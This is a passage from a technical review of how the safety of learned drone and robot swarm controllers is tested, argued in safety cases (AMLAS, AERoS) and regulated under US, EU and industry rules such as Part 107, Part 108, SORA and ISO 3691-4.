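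The penalty usually depends on the logarithm of each disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that end in a collision, the highest-scoring one is the most likely. For example, suppose the drones collide if five messages in a row are lost, which has a probability of 1%, or if a position error exceeds 3 m, which has a probability of 0.01%. The adversary should learn to block the messages, because that failure is more likely.

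*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review, cites uses of the method on airborne collision avoidance systems, flight management software and autonomous vehicles. The method produces a specific sequence of events that engineers can replay, along with its probability in the simulator. That probability is not the total chance of a collision, because thousands of less likely sequences may together pose a greater risk. The adversary may also miss the most likely failure. If the simulator assigns the wrong probability to lost messages, the method will rank the failures in the wrong order.

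### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

Importance sampling estimates the total probability of failure. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then weights each failure to correct for this.

Suppose a strong gust strikes one crossing in 1,000 and causes a collision in 2% of those cases, and the drones never collide otherwise. The collision probability per crossing is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000. Running 10,000 ordinary simulations would produce 0.2 collisions on average, so the tester would probably see none.

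Now the tester simulates a gust in half of the runs. About 5,000 of the 10,000 runs contain a gust, and about 100 of them end in a collision. Gusts are 500 times as common in the simulator as in reality, so each collision counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a collision. The estimate is

100 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00002

This answer is correct, with a margin of error of about 20%. Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to be as precise.

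The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequency of gusts is accurate. If strong gusts actually strike one crossing in 200, the true risk is five times as high as the estimate, but the simulated runs would look the same. The method can also miss a cause that the tester didn't think to make more common. Suppose late messages cause a collision in one calm crossing in 10,000. There is a 61% chance that the 5,000 calm runs would include no such collision, and the true risk would then be about six times the tester's estimate.

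Test conditions are harder to choose for large teams. Suppose each of twenty drones has an independent one in 1,000 chance of meeting a gust on a real mission. Then 98% of missions have no gusts. If the tester raised each drone's chance to 50%, only about one run in a million would have no gusts, so the test would almost certainly leave out the most common situation. The tester therefore has to choose conditions for the team as a whole, for instance by simulating a gust for only one or two drones at a time.

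A tester can use the cross-entropy method to choose test conditions instead of picking them by hand. The method simulates a batch of runs, keeps those that came closest to a collision, makes their conditions more common in the next batch, and repeats. If the early batches all lead towards one kind of failure, later batches may never produce the others.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply importance sampling to rare events that arise from an agent's own random choices. They alter the network's weights to make the event more common, then correct the estimate for the change. They evaluated the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some with a probability of one in a billion, and compared the results with independent estimates. They did not test it on robots. The method could suit a robot policy that chooses its actions at random,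 but the distilled drone policies always respond to the same observation in the same way, so any randomness comes from their surroundings.

Even perfect sampling can't correct for events that the simulator leaves out. If one real mission in 200 includes something missing from the simulator, such as a bird or a loose propeller, a million simulations without a failure could still leave an upper limit of about 0.5% on the real failure rate. Only real tests or a better simulator can reduce that part of the limit.

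### Checking recorded behaviour against rules

Counting collisions misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, and an outside assessor may not have access to the network. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by checking recordings of a robot's behaviour against rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about how measurements change over time.

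Two rules for the five-drone crossing might be:

- **Always:** every pair of drones stays more than 0.5 m apart.
- **Eventually:** within 60 seconds, every drone reaches its goal.

Each recording gets a robustness score, which measures by how much it meets or breaks a rule. For the separation rule, the score is the smallest distance between any two drones minus 0.5 m. A closest pass of 0.62 m scores +0.12, and one of 0.45 m scores −0.05. Five drones that stop and hover short of the middle satisfy the first rule but break the second, so checking both rules also detects deadlock.

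In ROVER, a person acting as a regulator examines the average score, the worst score and the average violation, then tells the designer which rules need attention. The designer changes the rewards and retrains the policy. Sakano and colleagues tried this on a racing game and on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and recorded each policy 100 times. The table shows the percentage of recordings that met each rule.

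| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Racing: stay below the speed limit | 30% | 83% |
| Racing: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Racing: after a sharp turn, wait to accelerate | 87% | 95% |
| Robot: end a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

The average rise is 39.5 percentage points. The paper reports 43.8, apparently because it counts the improvement on the sharp-turn rule as 53 points instead of 27.

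The percentage of recordings that break a rule does not show how badly they break it. After retraining, only one recording in 100 broke the track rule, but its score of −19 was as bad as the worst score before retraining. With one failure in 100 recordings, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 4.7%. The racing recordings all used the same track and conditions and differed only in the policy's random choices. Sakano and colleagues state that their method does not address rare events or how well the recordings cover possible situations.

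The tests covered one robot at a time. Testing a team would require a combined recording of every robot's position, with synchronised clocks, because even a short delay between two robots' recordings can change the apparent distance between them.

Sakano and colleagues also ran both policies on a real TurtleBot3, at half speed on a smaller course. Retraining smoothed the robot's path, but the robot turned more often than it had in simulation. The abstract gives a 27% improvement for the real robot, the same as the simulated rise from 9% to 36%, and the paper does not give the number of real runs. The rules need only recorded behaviour, so a tester could also apply them to real flights. This would avoid the simulator's errors, but the tester would again have few trials for calculating a limit.

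## How is the evidence assembled into a safety case for a whole swarm?

A barrier proof, 1,800 simulated episodes and 18 real flights each support a different conclusion, and none of them alone shows that a swarm is safe to use. A safety case connects such results to a claim about a stated use and lists the assumptions behind that connection. The University of York has published a method for building safety cases for learned components, and researchers have adapted it to swarms. No one appears to have completed a safety case for a learned swarm controller.

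### The parts of a safety case

For the five-drone crossing, a safety case might contain:

- **A claim:** the chance that any two drones touch is below 1% per crossing.
- **Operating conditions:** these five drones, this version of the software, an empty field and winds below 5 m/s.
- **Evidence:** the proof for the safety filter, the simulation results and the flight logs.
- **An argument:** the filter keeps the drones apart if they move as its model predicts, and the flight logs show that they do.
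- **Assumptions:** statements that the argument relies on without proving, such as position errors below 0.1 m.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim sits at the top and branches into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. A reviewer can then see which claims lack evidence.

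### York's guidance for learned components

AMLAS has six stages, which run alongside development. Suppose each drone in the crossing uses a neural network to spot the others on camera.

1. **Scope.** Engineers work out what the whole drone needs from the network. It might have to spot another drone 20 m away, because at a shorter distance the two could not brake in time.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn this into something measurable, such as the share of drones the network may miss, and the range of lighting in which it must meet that limit.
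3. **Data.** They specify images that are relevant (taken with the same camera), complete (covering all the lighting conditions), accurate (correctly labelled) and balanced (not nearly all taken from one side). They then collect separate sets for training, internal testing and verification.
4. **Training.** Developers train candidate networks, test them and record the reasons for their choices.
5. **Verification.** A sufficiently independent team tests the chosen network on images that the developers have never seen, or proves properties of it.
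6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network, test the complete drone, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold during operation.

Each stage also produces part of the argument, and together these parts form the safety case for the network. Developers must repeat the deployment stage for every update. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied AMLAS to a car's pedestrian-braking system, the process produces 34 items of evidence.

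AMLAS covers only the learned component. It assumes that the requirements from the first stage are correct, and the safety case for the whole system must justify them. As an example of verification evidence for AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues cite a proof that neural networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system give consistent advice. Bak and Tran later found that early networks for the same system could steer an aircraft into a near collision. A claim about the flight therefore needs more evidence than a proof about the network's advice.

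### Adapting the guidance to trial and error

AMLAS is mainly for networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Reinforcement learning has no such set, because the robot generates its own data as it acts. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces AMLAS's three data sets with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The developers don't see the verification plan.

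Imrie and colleagues use the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 1,000 internal tests, it reached its goal 60.2% of the time and averaged 16 steps in unsafe zones, so the developers passed it. The verification plan added 250 tests that started close to an obstacle. The vehicle reached its goal in 57.6% of these and averaged 23 steps in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage.

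The example also shows how evidence can fall short of a claim. With 1,000 tests, the measured success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. Missions took 16 steps on average, but some may have taken 20 or more.

An error in translating requirements into formulas can also break the link. The verification plan numbers a collision as outcome 2 and arrival as outcome 3, but its printed formulas require outcome 2 at least 60% of the time and outcome 3 at most 10%, so a vehicle would have to collide in most missions to pass. The reported results fit the intended requirements, so the mistake is probably only in the text, but a reviewer has to check for such errors.

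### AERoS, a version for swarms

Most standards for autonomous systems assume the V-model, in which engineers write requirements, design and build the system, and then test it before deployment. This suits a machine whose behaviour engineers can trace to the design of its parts. In a swarm, whether the robots satisfy a requirement such as "do not block the fire exit" may depend on how many of them gather near the door, which no one designed. Abeywickrama and colleagues argue that the V-model is unlikely to suit such emergent behaviour. Their process, AERoS, adapts the six stages of AMLAS and sets requirements for the swarm as a whole. As in AMLAS, engineers return to earlier stages when problems appear.

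| Stage | What it must produce | Example from the robot cloakroom |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hazards and safety requirements for the swarm | Robots may block a critical path |
| Safety requirements | Measurable limits, checked by experts and in simulation | Fewer than 10% of robots stationary outside the delivery area |
| Data | Test environments, measures of success and limits on what each robot can know | A robot receives data only from robots within 5 m |
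| Emergent behaviour | Rules for each robot, with a design log and test results | A limit on each robot's top speed |
| Verification | A result for each requirement and a log of the methods | Physical or simulated tests for faulty wheels, a probabilistic model for stationary robots |
| Deployment | Tests of the real swarm and a log of expected errors | A trial in a storage area away from emergency services |

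AERoS also requires limits for normal operation, partial failure and the worst acceptable case. For example, the cloakroom swarm must still meet some of its limits when half the robots have lost half their wheel motors.

Some of the example limits would be very hard to check, such as the 0.1% limit on extra high-impact collisions when some robots lose communication. The swarm must have fewer than one such collision a day in normal operation, and distinguishing an average of 1.000 a day from 1.001 would take millions of days of testing, even in simulation.

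AERoS treats emergence as the source of difficulty and does not cover learning. It suggests using AMLAS for any learned part of an individual robot. This approach does not cover policies trained as a team, where the learning itself shapes how the robots interact.

### The cloakroom tests

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested part of the cloakroom task with a mathematical model, two simulators and real robots. They call this a corroborative approach because each method can support or contradict the others.

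Five robots wander at random around a 3.7 m square arena, searching for three carriers, which are platforms for transporting items. They lift the carriers and take them to a deposit area along one wall. No robot may enter the 0.85 m by 1.85 m red zone in front of a fire exit, and at most one may enter the amber buffer around it. The 10% limit on stationary robots also applies, so with only five robots, none may stop for more than 10 seconds outside the deposit area.

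The mathematical model counts how many robots in the swarm are in each of six states. A robot is searching, picking up or dropping off, and during each of these it may or may not be avoiding an obstacle. For 50 robots, counting them this way instead of tracking each one reduces about 8 × 10³⁸ combinations to about 3.5 million.

At each step, a searching robot starts avoiding an obstacle with probability Pₐ, and otherwise finds a carrier with probability Pₛ. If N robots are searching, then on average:

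- N × Pₐ start avoiding something
- N × (1 − Pₐ) × Pₛ go to pick up a carrier
- N × (1 − Pₐ) × (1 − Pₛ) keep searching

With N = 10, Pₐ = 0.2 and Pₛ = 0.1, these averages are 2, 0.8 and 7.2 robots.

Counting in this way discards the robots' positions, which the fire-exit rule depends on, so the researchers added simulator data on when robots entered each zone. They ran 1,000 200-second trials in a simple simulator and 10 of the same length in a detailed one that uses the same code as the real robots, and averaged the results to fill in the model. They then used a model checker to examine about 55 properties and ran five trials with real robots.

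The model, both simulators and the real robots all showed robots breaking the fire-exit rule, but they disagreed on how much.

| Average time per trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---:|---:|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The detailed simulator made the swarm look safer than it was. If the rule had allowed robots to spend up to 60 seconds in the red zone, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in reality. Five real trials are too few to show how much of the difference is due to chance. The tracking system also sometimes lost track of robots, once for almost 23 seconds.

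Agreement between the model and the simulators is weak corroboration, because the model's numbers came from the simulators. The real trials were a more independent check, but the violation they confirmed was easy to find. The red zone covers about 11% of the arena, so five robots spread at random would have at least one in it for about 91 of the 200 seconds.

The one reported correction was to the simple simulator, which originally sent robots straight from picking up a carrier to searching again. The designers added a drop-off state after feedback from the verification engineers. In the model, robots also spent more time avoiding things than doing their task, so the researchers plan to add random time limits to avoidance. They also suggest using a Bluetooth beacon to keep robots away from the fire exit. They did not correct the detailed simulator to match the real robots because, they say,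 running enough physical trials to investigate the difference would cost too much. The robots used a random walk, so the study did not test a learned controller.

### A safety argument for ten drones

Suppose ten drones with a learned policy inspect a closed bridge. The main claim is that the chance of a collision between drones is below one in 1,000 per mission, in daylight and light wind. The policy proposes each movement, a barrier filter corrects it, and a separate monitor stops drones whose predicted paths overlap.

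| Link in the argument | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The claim covers the important hazards | Hazard analysis and expert review | It leaves out drones hitting the bridge or falling on people |
| The policy seldom creates a conflict | Simulation and a search for failures | The simulator leaves out gusts around the bridge |
| The filter resolves most conflicts | A proof and braking tests | Weak batteries lengthen the stopping distance |
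| The monitor catches the rest | Outdoor trials with forced conflicts | The bridge blocks radio messages |
| The filter and monitor fail independently | Analysis of shared parts | Both use the same wrong satellite position |
| The drones stay within the stated conditions | Wind sensors and flight logs | An update changes the policy |

As evidence for the monitor, a developer might cite the 140 forced conflicts that Phillips and colleagues detected in outdoor flights. Those flights used eight drones in an open field, without a learned policy, so the developer would have to justify applying the result to ten drones around a bridge.

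The independence of the filter and monitor is easy to overlook. Suppose the policy creates a conflict in 10% of missions, the filter fails to resolve 2% of those, and the monitor misses 2% of what remains. If the failures are independent, the collision risk is

0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00004

or one in 25,000 missions, far below the limit. Now suppose half of the filter's failures come from wrong satellite positions that also mislead the monitor. The risk becomes

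0.1 × (0.01 + 0.01 × 0.02) = 0.00102

which is just over the limit of one in 1,000. Tests of the filter alone would give the same result in both cases.

The safety argument in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* has a similar weakness. Giacomossi and colleagues reason that two drones collide only if both the planned separation and the last-moment avoidance fail. But the software for both safeguards runs on the same mission computer, so one fault could disable them together.

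Their design treats the swarm software as untrusted and puts a separate hardware monitor in charge of safety. They assume that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own faults add 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. To keep uncontrolled crashes below one in ten million hours, the monitor must catch a fraction C of the faults, where

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

so C must exceed 99.91%. They apply the same figure to dangerous commands from the swarm software, but compare the result with the target for crashes, although their target for collisions between drones is 100 times stricter. With C at 99.91%, meeting the collision target would require the swarm software to issue fewer than one dangerous command in about 900,000 hours. A developer would need about 2.7 million hours without such a command to support that rate by testing. The design exists only on paper, and the researchers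 leave hardware and flight tests to future work.

### When the conclusion comes first

Critics object that a safety case can end up justifying a decision an organisation has already made. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, found that the aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

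*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites a similar criticism from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, that people who set out to show a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The developer of the simulated delivery vehicle could have done this by reporting the 1,000 random tests and leaving out the 250 near an obstacle.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, accept that this bias is a credible risk, although Habli and Hawkins helped write York's guidance. They reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that developers only ever write safety cases at the end of a project, but acknowledge that very little research has tested whether safety cases work.

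One reply is independent review. In the delivery-vehicle example, the separate verification plan exposed a weakness that the developers' tests had missed. But independence isn't enough by itself. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ. A reviewer also needs the raw results and a duty to look for failures.

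Another reply is to keep checking the case after deployment. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) advises developers to monitor performance for "counter-evidence" of safety. If the case for the ten drones assumes position errors below 1.5 m and the logs show errors of 2 m, the operator can re-examine the case before a collision.

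Emergent behaviour is harder to monitor because engineers may not know what to look for. In the University of York's *Staff Spotlight Dr Calum Imrie* (2026), Imrie says no existing method predicts what behaviour will emerge. He is interested in measuring the degree of emergence in deployed systems, so that an unusual value could at least prompt an investigation.

### Uses since 2025

Recent work mostly applies these methods to single components or single robots. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) describes uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, but its worked example is an object detector for a self-driving car. The Military Aviation Authority lists AMLAS among the guidance developers can use, and recommends that early systems keep the learned model fixed after training. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026)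 reviews an assurance argument for one underwater vehicle with learned parts. *Safe-ROS* (2025) adds a formally verified safety system to one nuclear-inspection robot, and leaves a full safety argument and coordination between robots to later work.

The use of a safety case closest to a learned swarm controller is in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025). The paper replaces some of the claims in a safety case with questions, to make developers examine their designs more critically. Three experts answered the questions about their own projects, one of which used reinforcement learning to keep small drones apart. The published answers describe intended features, such as a display of the smallest distance between drones, and include no test results. An expert on a different drone project admitted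 having no complete answer when asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar situations, then assumed that the drones would already have some form of anomaly detection.

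## What do laws and standards require of autonomous swarms and fleets?

As of December 2026, most rules for drone swarms restrict how many drones one person may fly, where, and over whom. Rules for learned software are newer, still partly in draft, and mostly leave out reinforcement learning. An operator can get permission to fly a team with a learned controller, but none of the laws and standards described here explains how to show that robots trained as a team are safe together.

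### One pilot, one drone

In the US, *Part 107* of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, 2016) covers most drones under 55 pounds. It bars anyone from acting as pilot or visual observer for more than one drone at a time, and it requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone throughout the flight. The five-drone crossing would therefore need five pilots, and five observers if the pilots relied on them.

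These limits apply whether a person or a neural network steers the drone. An operator can ask the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to waive both, because the eCFR (2016) lists them as waivable. The FAA's instructions for applicants give light shows, agricultural surveys and large-scale mapping as examples of work for which it may let one pilot fly several drones, if automation and monitoring reduce the risk.

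An applicant for an FAA Part 107 waiver has to explain in writing how the operation will stay safe. For flights with several drones, the agency's *Part 107 Waiver Safety Explanation Guidelines and Guiding Questions* (2023) asks how the system prevents the drones from hitting one another, what they do when communication fails, and how the pilot will respond if several fail at once. It gives computer simulation as an example of preflight preparation. It does not ask how engineers made the controller, and it sets no maximum collision rate or minimum number of test flights. According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* page, the agency aims to decide within 90 days and rejects applications that do not identify hazards and propose ways to reduce them.

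One current example is the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency. It lets one pilot fly up to five drones until October 2028. Its conditions include:

- at least one visual observer, and a crew able to determine each drone's position, altitude and direction
- an area with restricted access and monitored boundaries
- a geofence (a programmed boundary) and a system for ending a flight, both checked in advance
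- redundant flight controls and radio links
- an audible and visible alarm when a drone malfunctions
- assurance that one system's failure will not cause an accident involving another drone.

The closed area and the flight-termination system limit the harm even if the controller is worse than its developers believe. The last condition deals with the swarm itself, but it covers only the failure of an individual system. It may not cover a case where all five drones run the same network and it steers them towards the same point, because every part may be working as built.

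The waiver limits flights to the locations and the drone make and model listed in the application. None of its 21 provisions mentions retraining. But the control system must keep precise control of every drone as described in the application, so a large change to that system could still put the operator outside the waiver's terms.

### Part 108 and flight beyond the pilot's sight

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rules are meant to make drone flights beyond visual line of sight routine. The FAA (2025) published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and it had drawn more than a million public comments by January 2026. The rules were still not law on 3 December 2026, when Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July. The legal deadline for issuing the final version, which may differ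 from the proposal, is 7 December.

The proposal would move responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene when necessary. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL (2025) quotes the agency's reasoning that the pilot's role has shrunk as the industry has come to rely on technology for safe flight.

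There is no fixed limit on the number of drones per person. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, explains that a coordinator could not take on more aircraft than he or she can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case. Permits for lower-risk work would also cap the size of a company's fleet, in some cases at 100 aircraft. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which involves a fuller review and a formal safety management system.

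The words "emergency conditions" matter for learned controllers because one software fault can affect many drones at once. Suppose a coordinator oversees 20 drones, and each needs help once every 10 hours on average. If the problems are independent, the coordinator gets a call about every half hour. But if a software update gives all 20 drones the same fault, the calls may come at the same time. A workload test based on normal flying would overstate how many drones the coordinator can manage.

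The aircraft would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. According to FlightGlobal, manufacturers would test the aircraft against industry standards that the FAA accepts, then submit a declaration of compliance for the FAA to approve. The FAA's fact sheet lists no separate requirements for learned control, so those standards would largely determine what evidence a developer needs.

Data service providers approved by the FAA could keep drones apart from one another and from crewed aircraft. Drones would also carry equipment to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their positions. These measures suit a delivery fleet whose drones fly separate routes, but are less suited to the five-drone crossing, where the drones have to manoeuvre around one another within seconds.

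The most disputed part of the proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their positions to give way to drones in some circumstances. The FAA reopened public comment on this in January 2026. Ryan notes that a later report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

### Ten drones through Europe's risk assessment

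The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories. The open category covers low-risk flights within fixed limits, and the certified category covers flights with risks closer to those of crewed aviation. Flights in the specific category, which lies between these two, generally need authorisation from a national authority, based on a risk assessment. A ten-drone inspection beyond the pilot's sight would normally fall in the specific category.

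The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, an international group of regulators. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted version 2.5 to European airspace and adopted it in *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025). SORA is an accepted way to comply with the law, but an operator may propose another.

SORA scores the danger to people on the ground and the danger to crewed aircraft separately, then combines the two scores into an assurance level from I to VI. Higher levels require stronger evidence.

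Take the ten drones inspecting a closed bridge. Suppose each is 0.6 m across and flies at no more than 10 m/s, the bridge is in the countryside, and one pilot supervises all ten from a van. The assessment has ten steps:

1. **Describe the operation.** The operator sets out the route, drones, crew and emergency procedures.
2. **Score the ground risk.** A table combines the drone's size and speed with the population density below. For small drones and 40 people per square kilometre, the score is 3.
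3. **Take credit for protecting people.** An observer watches the ground so that the drones can keep away from anyone who appears, which lowers the score to 2.
4. **Score the air risk.** The classes run from a (lowest) to d. Low flight in uncontrolled rural airspace is class b.
5. **Take credit for avoiding air traffic.** The operator could ask for reserved airspace but doesn't.
6. **Set the requirement for detecting aircraft.** In class b, the operator has to be able to detect about half of the aircraft that come near.
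7. **Find the assurance level.** A ground score of 2 and air class b give level II.
8. **Check containment.** The operator shows that a drone is unlikely to stray into neighbouring areas, with stricter requirements if those areas are crowded.
9. **Look up the safety objectives.** These cover matters such as training, maintenance, procedures and the radio link.
10. **Assemble the evidence.** The operator submits it all to the authority as a safety portfolio.

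JARUS (2024) divides each safety objective into integrity, which is the safety gain, and assurance, which is the method of proving it. For low assurance, the operator generally declares that it has met the objective. Medium assurance requires supporting evidence such as tests or analysis, and high assurance requires checks by a competent third party. At level II, most applicable objectives need only low assurance.

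Now move the same drones to a bridge in a town.

| | Country bridge | Town bridge |
|---|---:|---:|
| People per square kilometre | 40 | 4,000 |
| Initial ground score | 3 | 5 |
| Ground score with an observer | 2 | 4 |
| Air class | b | c |
| Assurance level | II | IV |
| Target for losing control of a drone | Once in 100 flight hours | Once in 10,000 flight hours |
| Hours without a failure needed to support the target | 300 | 30,000 |

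The last row applies the rule of three to the targets for each level. An operator can offer test flights as one kind of evidence, and EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) includes a term for functional test-based evidence. Ten drones could log 300 flight hours in 30 hours of flying, but those hours would not be independent.

At level IV, the European system also calls for EASA to verify the drone's design. In June 2026, EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, announced guidance for operators at levels III and IV on meeting the objectives that don't concern design (*New Publication*, 2026).

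### What SORA does with the number ten

SORA's ground-risk table has no entry for the number of drones, so one drone and ten identical drones get the same score. SORA's target is less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Ten drones flying for an hour add up to ten flight hours, so the permitted risk per hour of inspection is ten times as high as with one drone.

An average per flight hour is also the same whether ten drones crash separately or one fault drops all ten into the same street. The single fault is more worrying when every drone runs a copy of the same policy.

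SORA's air-risk steps concern collisions with crewed aircraft. A collision between two of the ten drones matters to the assessment mainly because the drones may then fall on someone. Over an empty, closed area, a swarm's drones could collide often and still pose little risk by SORA's measure. This is reasonable for protecting the public, but it makes a SORA approval weak evidence that the drones avoid hitting each other.

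Regulators have begun to address flights with several drones separately. EASA's text includes the term "multiple simultaneous operations", and JARUS has published an annex on managing them. Unmanned Airspace's *New JARUS document CS-UAS Annex B supports multiple simultaneous unmanned operations* reports that the annex covers both drones that fly independently and drones that fly relative to one another. EU Drone Port's *Management of Multiple Simultaneous UA Flight Operation* gives light shows and heavy lifting as examples of drones flying relative to one another.

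The distinction affects which commands a pilot can safely give. In a delivery fleet, the pilot can usually order one drone to land without disturbing the rest. In the five-drone crossing, a drone that stops becomes an obstacle for the other four, so the operator has to show that the emergency command is safe for the team.

SORA allows for operations with several drones but has no separate objective for learned control. An applicant has to address a neural network under the general objectives on design and reliability, which may require very little evidence about it at level II.

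### Why aviation software assurance fits neural networks poorly

Software for crewed aircraft usually follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US body RTCA that EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Engineers break down what the system must do into detailed software requirements. They link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise, and they must explain or remove any code that corresponds to no requirement.

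Suppose a drone must stop approaching when a neighbour is within a metre. In hand-written software, a reviewer can find the line that compares the distance with one metre. In a neural network, the behaviour depends on thousands of numbers that also affect what the drone does in other situations, so the reviewer can't link the requirement to any one of them.

Test coverage is also much less informative. The code that runs a network is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, and a single input may execute nearly all of it. If one input switched on all 300 ReLU units in an ACAS Xu network and another switched them all off, the two tests would exercise every unit in both states but cover only two of about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states.

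Engineers can use the conventional process to show that the flight computer runs the trained network correctly, with the right numbers and within the time limit, but they cannot use it to show that the network learned the right behaviour.

EASA proposes "learning assurance", which adds requirements for the data, the training process and the evidence that a model works on new inputs. The agency's *Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) covers systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them. A swarm that avoids collisions faster than a pilot could intervene would come closer to the agency's third level, advanced automation, which the paper leaves to later guidance. The paper also defers reinforcement learning, and it assumes that developers freeze the model before approval. EASA's formal proposals on trustworthy AI in aviation, put forward in November 2025, have a similar scope.

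SAE International, a US engineering body, and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025. The planned first edition covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and does not change in service. Most team policies in research on learned collision avoidance fall outside this scope because they were trained by trial and error.

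A distilled policy might fit the draft standard better. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin trained some of their drone policies purely by copying a filter's corrections, which is a form of supervised learning. A developer could document the copied examples much like any other data set, but would still have to show how the policy behaves in flight among other drones, which the draft standard was not designed for.

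### Letting a monitor carry part of the burden

F3269, a standard that ASTM International published in 2017 and revised in 2021, instead describes run-time assurance, which lets developers concentrate the strictest checks on the monitor, the backup controller and the switching mechanism. The standard can cover a learned controller because it applies to any function too complex to assure by the usual methods.

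For example, suppose a learned policy would lose control of a drone once in 10 flight hours. To meet the level IV target of once in 10,000 hours, the monitor and backup would have to prevent at least 999 of every 1,000 such events. Supporting this by testing would take about 3,000 independent dangerous events in which they prevented every loss of control. The developer can create these events deliberately, which takes much less flight time than the 30,000 hours needed for them to occur on their own.

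The developer still has to show that the events resemble those in real use and that the monitor doesn't share a fault with the policy. F3269 is also a voluntary standard, so a developer can use it for a particular approval only if the authority accepts it.

The standard covers the behaviour of an aircraft and its systems, but does not provide a method for a whole swarm. If all ten monitors at the bridge switch to their backup controllers at once, the backups have to be safe together. This might be simple for drones that hover, but each fixed-wing drone's backup turn has to stay clear of the other nine.

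### Warehouse robots

ISO 3691-4 (current edition 2023) is the main international standard for driverless industrial trucks, including automated guided vehicles and many autonomous mobile robots. In the US, the robotics industry's R15.08 standard covers industrial mobile robots, with one part for manufacturers and another for companies that install the robots at a site.

ISO 3691-4 sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as detecting people and braking. For detecting people, it generally requires "performance level d", which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Testing a complete robot for that long would be impractical, so manufacturers meet the requirement by using certified components, such as laser scanners designed to detect their own faults, and analyzing how those components could fail.

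This allows learned navigation. A neural network can plan the route while a certified scanner stops the robot if a person comes too close, regardless of what the network does. As with a safety filter, a fleet operator can retrain the planner without changing the safety function, provided the new planner keeps the robot within its approved speed and load.

The arrangement depends on the robot being safe when it stops, and it protects people better than it protects the fleet's work. The standards address the use of several robots mainly through site layout, zones and installation. They contain no test for deadlocks or traffic waves caused by a learned policy. These usually affect only efficiency, but they become a safety problem if a blocked robot closes an escape route.

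### The EU's machinery and AI laws

The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It requires the control system of autonomous mobile machinery to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and a supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions by software and keep the data for a year.

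The regulation requires an independent assessment of safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This clearly covers a detector that keeps learning during operation. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a network that developers trained once and then fixed, because one could argue either that the network's behaviour evolved during training or that it no longer evolves.

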